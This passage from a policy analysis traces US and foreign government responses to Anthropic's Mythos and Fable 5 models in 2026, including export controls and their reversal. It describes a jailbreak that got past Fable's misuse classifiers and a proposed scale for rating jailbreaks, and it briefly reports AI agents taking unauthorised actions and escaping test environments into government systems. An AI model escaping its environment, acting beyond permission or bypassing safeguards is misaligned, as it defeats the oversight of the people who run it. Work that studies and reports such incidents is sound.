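Capability alone cannot explain that difference. The costly-signal explanation can, if withholding Mythos convinced officials that it was unusually dangerous. But other causes are at least as plausible. Mythos came first, and OpenAI's version for defenders still blocked some tasks, such as stealing passwords and writing malware, whereas Anthropic did not automatically block Glasswing participants' requests. OpenAI had also accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work, while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court. The comparison with GPT-5.5 therefore cannot separate the effect of the withholding from the effect of officials' hostility to Anthropic.

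Concern about banks explains why the Treasury became so important, but the alarm seems to have begun with officials rather than bankers, since Bessent and Powell called the meeting and gave the warning. Bloomberg noted that none of Anthropic's published examples specifically concerned financial institutions, although one browser flaw could have let a malicious website read data from a victim's bank. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Wiles was receptive to Bessent's concerns about the financial sector, which helped to reopen talks with Anthropic. In 2019, GPT-2 had not threatened any group as easy to identify as the banks. Their exposure gave a powerful department a reason to act, but Bessent's concern still depended on what Mythos could do.

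The explanation based on earlier plans has better evidence than the one anonymous source who told Axios that the Pentagon testing framework was well advanced and predated the release of Mythos. A second source agreed that the framework was well advanced but did not date it to before the release. In February, Cairncross said publicly that his office was developing an AI security framework, according to Washington Technology's *White House cyber shop is crafting AI security policy framework* (2026). In March he proposed a group through which AI companies could share information about threats, Cybersecurity Dive reported. On 11 March the White House held a meeting about using AI to defend federal networks. The 2025 action plan's call for testing and CAISI's voluntary tests also predated Mythos.

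These plans probably supplied much of the order's content. The clearinghouse resembles the information-sharing group, and the order extends existing voluntary testing. But the framework that Axios described concerned models that governments wanted to use, not early access to any powerful commercial model. Cairncross's February remarks were about building security into American AI systems without making it a "friction point for innovation". The earlier plans did not give the NSA's director the power to decide which models were covered, and they do not explain why officials met so urgently in April. In Kingdon's terms, the policy stream held many more proposals than in 2019, but it still took an event to move them forward.

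Sacks, the main defender of the hands-off policy, left his post in late March, just before officials began to change course. His absence may have made it easier for Bessent and Wiles to take charge, but it does not explain why they focused on hacking, since new advisers could have taken up jobs, children's safety or any other worry about AI. Sriram Krishnan, another architect of the hands-off policy, planned to leave at the end of June, so his departure cannot explain an order signed on June 2.

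Personnel explain more of the final outcome. After Sacks rejoined the argument in May, the signing fell through and the period was shortened from 90 days to 30. The models had not become less capable in those twelve days, so a change in capability does not explain the shorter period. Sacks had this influence without his old post, which suggests that access to the president mattered more than job titles.

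Hassett mentioned the withholding of Mythos as one of the steps keeping people safe, but officials rarely gave it as a reason to believe Anthropic's warnings. Some saw it as a reason to doubt them, as the complaint about "fear tactics" shows. Giving up sales is most useful as evidence of a company's sincerity to someone who cannot check its claims directly. The withholding may therefore have helped Anthropic get a hearing in March, before officials could test the model, but there is no public record of those conversations. Once the NSA was using Mythos, officials had better evidence than Anthropic's willingness to lose sales.

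The model's capability, which officials learned about through private briefings and then through use, is therefore the best explanation for the government's concern. If Anthropic had sold Mythos with safeguards, as OpenAI sold GPT-5.5, Bessent would probably still have warned the banks. The withholding more clearly affected the form of the government's response. Agencies had to negotiate for the model because Anthropic would not sell it openly, and officials could object to Anthropic's list of chosen users. The framework in the June order also assumes that developers will release dangerous models in stages, first to trusted partners and later to others. Anthropic and OpenAI were already doing this with their least restricted hacking models. But Anthropic, the more cautious company, met more official resistance when it tried to widen access. The next developer with such a model could reasonably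 conclude that withholding it would invite the same treatment.

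## The export-control directive of June 2026 and its reversal

On 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed the voluntary testing order, Anthropic put a model as capable as Mythos on general sale. On 12 June the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use the model, and that night Anthropic switched it off for everyone. Commerce dropped the requirement on 30 June. According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the licence requirement was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

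### One model, two versions

Anthropic released the model in two forms: Fable 5, which anyone could buy, and Mythos 5, which lacked the safeguards against hacking and went only to organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Both cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

Fable's main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check each conversation for signs of misuse. If a classifier flagged a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Opus 4.8 also took over if someone seemed to be collecting Fable's answers to train a competing model, a practice known as distillation. In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that the classifiers stepped in during fewer than 5 percent of sessions, and that they would sometimes block harmless requests. The classifiers were very important, given what Mythos could do. Axios' *Anthropic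 releases Mythos-level model for general use* noted that in recent tests Mythos had needed only 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows.

A jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests so that a model's safeguards fail. Most jailbreaks unlock one kind of answer, but a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks. Before the launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak in Fable, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. Britain's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short first test. Anthropic admitted at launch that probably nobody could rule out universal jailbreaks. It hoped to make them so slow and costly to find that it would catch attackers before they succeeded, and it kept customers' data for 30 days to help detect them.

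Anthropic told the government several times that the release was coming, and officials did not object, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Anthropic later said it had explicit approval. The company could not have used the voluntary framework in Trump's order, because officials had until the beginning of August to design it.

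### From a phone call to a shutdown

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the most detailed reconstruction, drawing on conversations with more than half a dozen people involved. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was talking to White House officials about something else when he mentioned that his researchers had found a jailbreak in Fable. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

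Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, starting early that day. A source on Anthropic's side said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down, and would not describe the threat. Fable was still running at 5:21 p.m., when a letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Both versions were offline by about 10 p.m., but Anthropic's older models stayed on sale.

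### How using a model became an export

American export law covers technology as well as goods. If a company in California gives controlled technology to a German engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to Germany, known as a "deemed export". The rule applies to anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce privately tell one company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Commerce had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to the letter's text, which Bloomberg obtained and News Times (2026) reprinted, Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model to any country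 or to any foreign person "wherever located". Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties.

The directive allowed Americans to keep using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way of checking its users' nationality. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed out that people sign up with little more than an email address and can disguise their location with cheap software. The directive also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, possibly including some of the researchers it needed to fix the safeguards. The only way Anthropic could comply that evening was to switch off both models for everyone.

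Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

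Both grounds have problems. The military-intelligence rule applies to a list of countries, but Lutnick applied the requirement worldwide. On the interim controls, two House members from each party asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency process and given the public notice that the 2018 act requires. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked what evidence Commerce had and whether it had held every company's models to the same standard.

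A more basic doubt is whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. Fable's customers receive answers to their questions, but never the model's weights. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* draws a comparison with ordinary software, where the deemed-export rule covers human-readable source code but not the object code that a computer runs, even though an engineer can, with effort, partly reconstruct the source code from the object code.

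The government had two possible replies. It could argue that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities through its answers, so giving access amounts to handing over the technology. The object-code comparison weakens this argument, because the law ignores the possibility of laborious extraction there too. Or it could adopt Rozenshtein's theory that some answers are themselves controlled technology, for instance those containing the information needed to build cyberattack tools. That theory might justify blocking particular answers, but Lutnick's letter named the two models and did not mention particular answers.

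Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground". On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to strike down the directive. Commerce lifted the controls a week later but did not give up its claim to the power to impose them.

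### What Amazon found

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify several flaws in software. In its first response, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix it. The company wrote that the flaws it saw in a demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

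On 30 June, after reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon for two weeks, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Its first statement had not mentioned this. But every other model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including Anthropic's own small model, Haiku 4.5, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If those tests are right, cutting off foreigners' access to Fable did not stop China from getting any of the capabilities described in Amazon's report.

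Sacks, giving the government's side, said a "highly credible" partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak that could make Fable work as a cyberweapon. He said officials reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

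Officials had some reason to worry that the bypass might work on harder tasks, although it had so far produced only easy results. Anthropic replied that it worked only on mostly harmless requests that the company had set its classifiers to block as a safety margin. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions any defender would. She considered the government's response "way out of line" with the findings.

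In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, gave Congress a different explanation. He said the directive was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global (2026). He said that such assessments were CAISI's job. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns.

The timing makes this hard to accept as the whole story. The government helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch and let the release go ahead. Three days later it wanted the model withdrawn within 90 minutes, and the main new evidence described publicly is Amazon's report. Anthropic also says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and improved safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

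Amazon's motives are unclear. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a lot to lose from a shutdown. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often consult it about security and that it keeps those conversations private.

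### The Korean telecom company and the Chinese connection

Reports of a Chinese connection combined two separate allegations. The better documented one concerns Mythos Preview and began before Fable existed as a product.

In April the White House had objected when Anthropic wanted to give Mythos to more organisations. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarise, the administration later approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. The additions included a South Korean telecom company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Other outlets named it as SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile carrier.

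SK Telecom said there was "no basis" for linking it with China, and Tom's Hardware reports that its Chinese revenue in 2024 was only about $1.9 million. The White House asked Anthropic to cut the company off, and Anthropic did. According to an official account in Axios' *They screwed us*, the administration threatened export controls at that point. A source close to Anthropic said there was no such threat, which matches Wired's reporting.

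The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls on Anthropic before Fable came out. In Kingdon's terms, the proposal was ready before the policy window opened, which helps explain how Commerce could produce an unprecedented legal instrument about a day after Jassy's call.

Semafor reported the second allegation, citing unnamed sources who said the government suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak Amazon found. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had never raised the matter in their talks, and that the company bars anyone in China from using its products. Sacks did not mention a Chinese group in his public account, although it would have strengthened his case.

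### Bad relations, or revenge?

Several officials blamed the shutdown on poor manners and a lack of trust. One told Axios that some colleagues who had argued for giving Anthropic another chance now felt betrayed: "They screwed us." Another source said that the company and the administration seemed to "speak in different languages". Officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the June order, although the order asked for voluntary cooperation under a framework that nobody had written yet.

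Personal friction could explain why a disagreement over one technical report ended in an ultimatum, but not why it came on 12 June, since relations had been worse in March.

Others suspected revenge for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which was still in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the directive and wrote that each day proved the Pentagon right to have thrown the company out. Adam Thierer of R Street told Politico that the administration's priorities had apparently shifted to "taking down Anthropic" (republished by R Street as *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks*, 2026). Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, could not tell whether this was "lawfare" against one company or extreme hawkishness about security. Anthropic's public statement called the affair a misunderstanding and did not allege retaliation.

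The main evidence for this theory is that the government left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alone, even though it could find the same flaws. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. That is a fair reason to watch Anthropic more closely, but not to recall a product over results that weaker models could match.

Sacks and a White House official denied that the directive was linked to the Pentagon dispute. Their denials alone are weak evidence, but the administration's later conduct partly supports them. It restored the models after 18 days, and in the meantime it also asked OpenAI, which it had good relations with, to hold back a new model. Hostility probably made officials less patient with Anthropic, but there is no direct evidence that it was the reason for the directive.

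### How the controls came off

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington for talks by 14 June. According to press accounts, officials demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no company can yet build. The talks ended on 16 June without a deal. Two days later, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a way to judge how serious future jailbreaks are. Anthropic could meet a requirement of that kind, unlike the earlier demand for perfect safeguards.

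On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described these partners as American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Mythos 5, the version without hacking safeguards, therefore came back first, for users the government had approved, while Fable 5, the version with safeguards, remained unavailable to the public. Officials apparently had more confidence in limiting access to approved users than in relying on classifiers.

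The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but the classifier also raised more false alarms during ordinary programming.

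Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each one on four points:

- how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little work it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak would have scored low on the first point.

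Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and to assign staff to help officials test them. It would report serious jailbreaks quickly and set aside computing power for government research. Some of this continued nearly two years of cooperation. All the commitments were formally voluntary, but Anthropic announced them on the day the government lifted a ban on the company's best product.

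Not everything went back to how it was on 11 June. Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the government over which of its other Glasswing partners, domestic and foreign, could have Mythos 5.

### What spread to other companies

On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced three new models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna. It had planned a wide release, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials, according to *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). Quartz (2026) called the partners "government-approved", which is slightly stronger than OpenAI's own wording. OpenAI said it expected to release the models widely within weeks and did not want this process to become the "long-term default".

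After the Fable shutdown, an official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. The request fit that standard for Sol, which was about as good as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench and used about a third as many output tokens. Capability is a less convincing reason for holding back Terra, which OpenAI described as comparable to GPT-5.5, a model already on general sale.

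In April, officials had only asked Anthropic to wait before adding partners, but by mid-July the government seemed to be choosing the partners itself. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report that both Anthropic and OpenAI needed approval for their lists of partners, under a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disagreed.

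On 5 June, a week before the Fable directive, Trump signed a separate measure, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in the military and the intelligence agencies. It requires those agencies to make sure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can, without the government's approval, block, disable, degrade or significantly alter an AI system that American forces depend on. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated" conduct at odds with the memorandum's policies. They can grant exceptions of up to a year, for example for testing or mission-critical work.

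The Council on Foreign Relations notes that most observers took this as a response to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, in which the company had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The memorandum doesn't mention usage limits as such, though many summaries describe it as an order to drop any company that limits how the government uses its AI. One restrictive clause in one contract might not amount to a repeated pattern, but a company that insisted on such limits with several agencies would be taking a serious risk. The White House's stated reasons, in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), were faster adoption and an end to dependence on single suppliers.

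The exceptions may also have been useful to the government. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mentions reports that Anthropic's engineers were helping the NSA use Mythos in operations against adversaries while the Pentagon was fighting the company in court.

### A "de-facto licensing regime"?

That phrase came from an unnamed person who spoke to Axios just after the shutdown and predicted that companies "will not screw with the White House". Anthropic's licence requirement was formal rather than de facto, because Lutnick's letter imposed it explicitly.

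R Street argued that the directive imposed the mandatory licensing of frontier models that the June order had explicitly barred. But the order's clause applied only to the order's section on model testing, and Commerce relied on the 2018 act, so the directive didn't break the order's terms. The directive was hard to reconcile with Sacks' praise for the clause, since he later defended a licence requirement.

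For other developers, calling this a licensing system is about half right. The government had shown that it could take a product off the market in an evening, and OpenAI complied with its next request. But a licensing system normally has a published threshold, an application process, a deadline and a way to appeal, and developers had none of these. They may even have been worse off than under a formal system, where a licence would at least have given them a document to rely on. Anthropic gave notice of its release, let the government test the safeguards and heard no objection, yet its product was taken off the market three days after launch.

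Critics objected to the directive for different reasons. R Street argued that export controls work on chips and missiles because inspectors can count them, but that an American with access to a model can forward its answers abroad. It also warned that any later administration could use the same power against a company it disliked. Chatham House was more troubled by the inconsistency, and added that restricting models just before release does not slow the development of the next ones. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress feared that companies would become less open with the government about what their models can do. That would be a serious problem, because the administration's response to Mythos had begun with Anthropic's private warnings.

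The administration argued that it had no better option. "Our hands were tied," a White House official told Axios. Kessler told Congress that an "is informed" letter does not need the interagency review that a licence application gets. Mayer Brown doubted much of the legal reasoning but accepted that the models' reported abilities gave the government some factual basis for fearing their use by foreign military intelligence. A slow process is also of little use to officials if a company won't pause a release they believe is dangerous. But the government never published the evaluation it said it had acted on. The public evidence about the jailbreak comes mostly from Anthropic and an expert Anthropic chose, and it suggests that the danger was small.

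Both sides accepted that the government should sometimes be able to stop a release. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that Amodei had called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" two days before the directive. His essay also proposed a government power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in the June order. He expected the government to write more rules for frontier releases, but told the committee he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

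## How other governments responded to Mythos

The US Commerce Department could take Fable 5 off the market with one letter because Anthropic is an American company. No other government had that power, and most seem to have had less warning of Mythos than officials in Washington, whom Anthropic briefed weeks before announcing it. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, talked about waking up on what he thought was Friday 10 April to learn that Anthropic might have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world" open, according to Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026). Central bankers abroad apparently learned of Mythos at about the same time as the public, so for them it was closer to a focusing event in Birkland's sense than it was for the Trump administration.

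The table lists the first public step by a national or EU body and the most substantial result. No sponsor of a law or binding rule adopted in these places since April appears to have credited Mythos with prompting it.

| Government | First body to act | Date | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Bank of Canada | By 10 April | Meeting with lenders, later guidance |
| United Kingdom | Bank of England and AI Security Institute (AISI) | By 13 April | Published tests, guidance, a planned consultation |
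| European Union | European Central Bank (ECB) | By 15 April | A deadline for banks' defence plans, under an existing law |
| India | Finance ministry | 23 April | Meeting with banks |
| Japan | Financial Services Agency | 24 April | Working group |

### Financial authorities move first

The Bank of Canada called a meeting with the country's major lenders within three days of Anthropic's announcement. The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days* described it as an emergency session, like the one Bessent and Powell held in Washington. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, also met Anthropic in April and praised it for limiting access. The Canadian government later published non-binding security guidance on frontier AI. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Canada, Britain and the United States, warned that the hacking threat from frontier models was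 months away rather than years.

The Bank of England responded through an existing forum, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which it co-chairs with the industry body UK Finance. Mythos was on the agenda for the group's next meeting, with the Treasury, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the National Cyber Security Centre attending, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026). Afterwards the co-chairs announced that the industry "is prepared for these developments", as quoted in teiss' *UK financial sector prepared for Mythos and others*. Their assessment was calmer than Bailey's earlier remarks, and the group's members include the firms being assessed. On 15 April the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, published an open letter warning all businesses, not just financial firms, about AI-assisted attacks.

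ECB supervisors were gathering information on Mythos by mid-April. Unlike the Americans, they planned to raise it in their regular conversations with banks, according to Reuters' *ECB to warn bankers about new Anthropic model risks, source says* (2026). India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, met banks and officials on 23 April. The next day, officials and companies met at Japan's Financial Services Agency and agreed to set up a working group on the threat. Australia's bank supervisor met banks several times, but the country's AI policy changed only after a later, unrelated incident.

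Financial authorities moved first in most places, although not all of them were supervisors. The Bank of Canada does not supervise commercial banks, and in India a ministry called the meeting. Britain is a partial exception, because AISI, which is not a financial authority, published results from its own tests of Mythos on 13 April and must have started them earlier.

Financial officials were well placed to respond because they already met the largest banks regularly, could bring a small number of firms together at short notice, and had just watched the US Treasury do so. But much of the coverage came from Reuters and Bloomberg, which write largely for investors and were more likely to notice a central bank calling in lenders than a health ministry calling its hospitals. The pattern may therefore be somewhat weaker than it looks.

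### What the supervisors asked for

On 15 May the Bank of England, the Treasury and the FCA told firms in a joint statement to make sure their boards understood frontier AI, fix software flaws faster and on a larger scale, check their suppliers and prepare to recover quickly from an attack. They added in a note at the end that the statement was "not intended to introduce new expectations". The Bank's resilience group followed with guidance in June.

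The ECB was stricter. On 7 July its chief supervisor, Claudia Buch, wrote to the heads of the large banks it oversees and gave them until 31 October to submit plans for countering AI-enabled attacks. Her letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), also postponed the banks' annual questionnaire on computer risks from September to February so that their staff could concentrate on the plans. Bailey called the ECB's warning sensible, but told reporters the same day that his own approach was "not about issuing edicts" (Canepa, *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*).

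Buch set the ECB's new deadline under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, an EU law from 2022 that already required banks to manage such risks. Banks that ignored the deadline would face no fine or formal sanction, according to The Next Web's *ECB tells Europe’s big banks to plan for AI cyber threats*, though the ECB might use the plans to compare lenders and press the slowest. Banks still had reason to comply, because the 2022 law is binding and a supervisor's displeasure matters to them. The EU's other financial supervisors also relied on that law. Linklaters' *EU supervisors suggest how financial firms should prevent, detect and manage AI* describes their joint statement on how firms should adapt the controls they already had under it.

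Britain may go further. In a letter to the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee, Bailey (2026) wrote that the Bank of England was considering whether firms needed stronger ways to recover, such as the ability to rebuild a system from bare hardware in an isolated environment, or a stand-in facility that could keep a minimum service running. The Bank also plans a consultation on cyber risk, which UK Finance (2026) considered the main commitment in the Bank's July report on financial stability. A consultation could lead to binding rules, but they would apply to banks, not AI developers.

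Bailey and Buch differed on how much of the threat to attribute to Mythos. Bailey wrote that the Bank had been focused on the problem since the model's release, and that Mythos was the first to reach this level of hacking ability. He added that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had since shown a similar leap. Buch did not name Mythos and told banks that the threat was not "tied to any single tool". Both worried about a capability that several developers would soon have. Neither cited Anthropic's restraint as evidence that the danger was real.

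Officials also worried that fixing software flaws could itself disrupt banks. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), an EU body that monitors dangers to the whole financial system, raised its assessment of cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June. Its *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026) explains that banks normally test a software fix before installing it, to make sure it doesn't break something else. If AI models revealed too many serious flaws at once, banks would have to leave some of them open or install fixes with less testing, and those fixes could cause outages even without an attack.

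### Waiting for access

Governments outside the United States put far more effort into getting access to Mythos for their banks and security agencies than into seeking new powers over Anthropic. Some officials who wanted access also approved of the restriction. The ECB's president, Christine Lagarde, praised Anthropic in April for limiting access. By early May she was saying that lack of access put the ECB at a disadvantage, according to The Standard's *ECB urges banks to quickly prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks*. Her colleague Frank Elderson told banks not to wait for the model, saying "Lack of access is not an excuse for inaction," according to Politis' *ECB Urges Banks To Prepare for AI-Assisted Cyberattacks*.

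British banks expected to get Mythos quickly, and on 17 April The Guardian's *Finance leaders warn over Mythos* (2026) reported that British institutions would get access within days. On 29 May Bailey said the banks still did not have it, although Anthropic was willing to share the model on a trial basis, according to Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*. The White House objected to wider access in late April, which may explain part of the delay. In his July letter Bailey still defended "some level of restricted access" as an important way to manage the danger.

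AISI was in a better position than the banks because it had tested Mythos itself, so British officials did not have to rely on Anthropic's or Washington's account. The testing also gave Britain something to offer other countries. In late April, Kendall said that many of them wanted to learn from AISI's work and that Britain would cooperate on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

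The EU had no such head start. The European Commission, the EU's executive, negotiated with Anthropic for weeks and received what the Miami Herald called "extensive information", but not the model. Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Meanwhile, OpenAI gave the Commission access to one of its new models, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Commission officials were due to visit Anthropic in San Francisco on 28 May. Over the following weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

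ENISA and Anthropic had not yet agreed on how to keep the model secure when, on 12 June, the export-control directive barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The EU probably lost only the offer of access, although Chatham House wrote that it lost access itself days after receiving the offer. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that the invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", as quoted in MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). The Commission planned to "intensify" the talks. The directive may not have been the only obstacle, since the security terms were still unsettled and Anthropic had made its offer before releasing either model named in the directive. A week after the controls ended, euro zone banks still had no access to Mythos, Canepa reported.

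Allies' access to Mythos 5 remained unsettled even after Commerce lifted the directive. Discussions at the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, included a "trusted partners" scheme that would give certain countries access to the most advanced models. Chatham House mentioned attempts to negotiate one but no agreement, and feared it would deepen worries about a gap between countries with and without access. The ESRB had a similar concern within Europe, calling for "adequate and proportionate access" for the EU and its member states and warning that admitting only some institutions or countries would fragment the single market in finance.

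The Standard reported in May that Europe could fall further behind other countries, and pointed to Japan's three largest banks, which appeared likely to get Mythos. In April, a member of a Chinese think tank reportedly asked for access at a conference in Singapore, and Anthropic refused. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it did not know about the approach and denied any government link to it, but US officials thought Beijing had almost certainly directed it.

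Dependence on American models prompted at least one European project. By mid-May, Mistral, a private French developer, was working on a model for banks that could not get Mythos. Mistral had a commercial interest in serving customers that Anthropic had turned away, and there is no public sign that a government commissioned the work. There is also no good evidence that the model matched Mythos.

### Options without a frontier developer

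A government with no frontier developer in its territory has weaker tools than the Trump administration had. It can regulate the banks and utilities that an attacker might target, test models that foreign companies agree to share, or pay for a domestic alternative. It can also set conditions for selling AI in its market, but those conditions give it little influence over a model that the developer isn't selling there.

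The EU came closest to having legal power over Mythos. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, has stricter rules for the most capable general-purpose models and can apply to foreign companies, for instance when a product sold in the EU contains their model. A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that once the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed. It is uncertain whether the act would have covered a model that Anthropic kept from general sale. The power also predated Mythos, and Regnier wanted to use it to get access to the model rather than to stop its release.

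Britain had no equivalent law and relied on developers to volunteer their models for testing by AISI. The government's legislative programme of 13 May contained no AI bill, as Jones (2026) noted in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*. In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing but did not rule out legislation. By then AISI had seen agents based on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol take unauthorised actions during security tests. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that these incidents had made the debate more urgent.

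In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) proposed only to explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, perhaps with a way to report serious AI incidents and near misses. The government had introduced that bill in November 2025, five months before Mythos. It presented the possible additions mainly as protection against AI agents that escape human control, so there is little basis for crediting them to Anthropic's decision in April.

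In November *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed gaps in British law, including the lack of any statutory power to obtain access to a model or to stop one. The committee, too, referred to agents that had broken out of test environments and entered government systems. On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, called for developers to let independent researchers examine advanced models before release. She compared AISI's annual budget of £80 million with worldwide spending on AI of more than £2 trillion.

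The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a British testing law the next day. He argued that most frontier models come from the United States and China, so Britain could lose access to the technology it needed for its own defence if it passed a law alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The government preferred to seek common standards through its G20 presidency in 2027.

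Reynolds' fear is plausible for a medium-sized market, since a developer could release its models there later or not at all. But regulation does not always drive developers away. OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model even though the EU already had an AI law. Having no testing law did not guarantee Britain access to models either. In June, British customers lost Fable 5 for more than two weeks because of a decision made in Washington.

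## Australia after an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare portal

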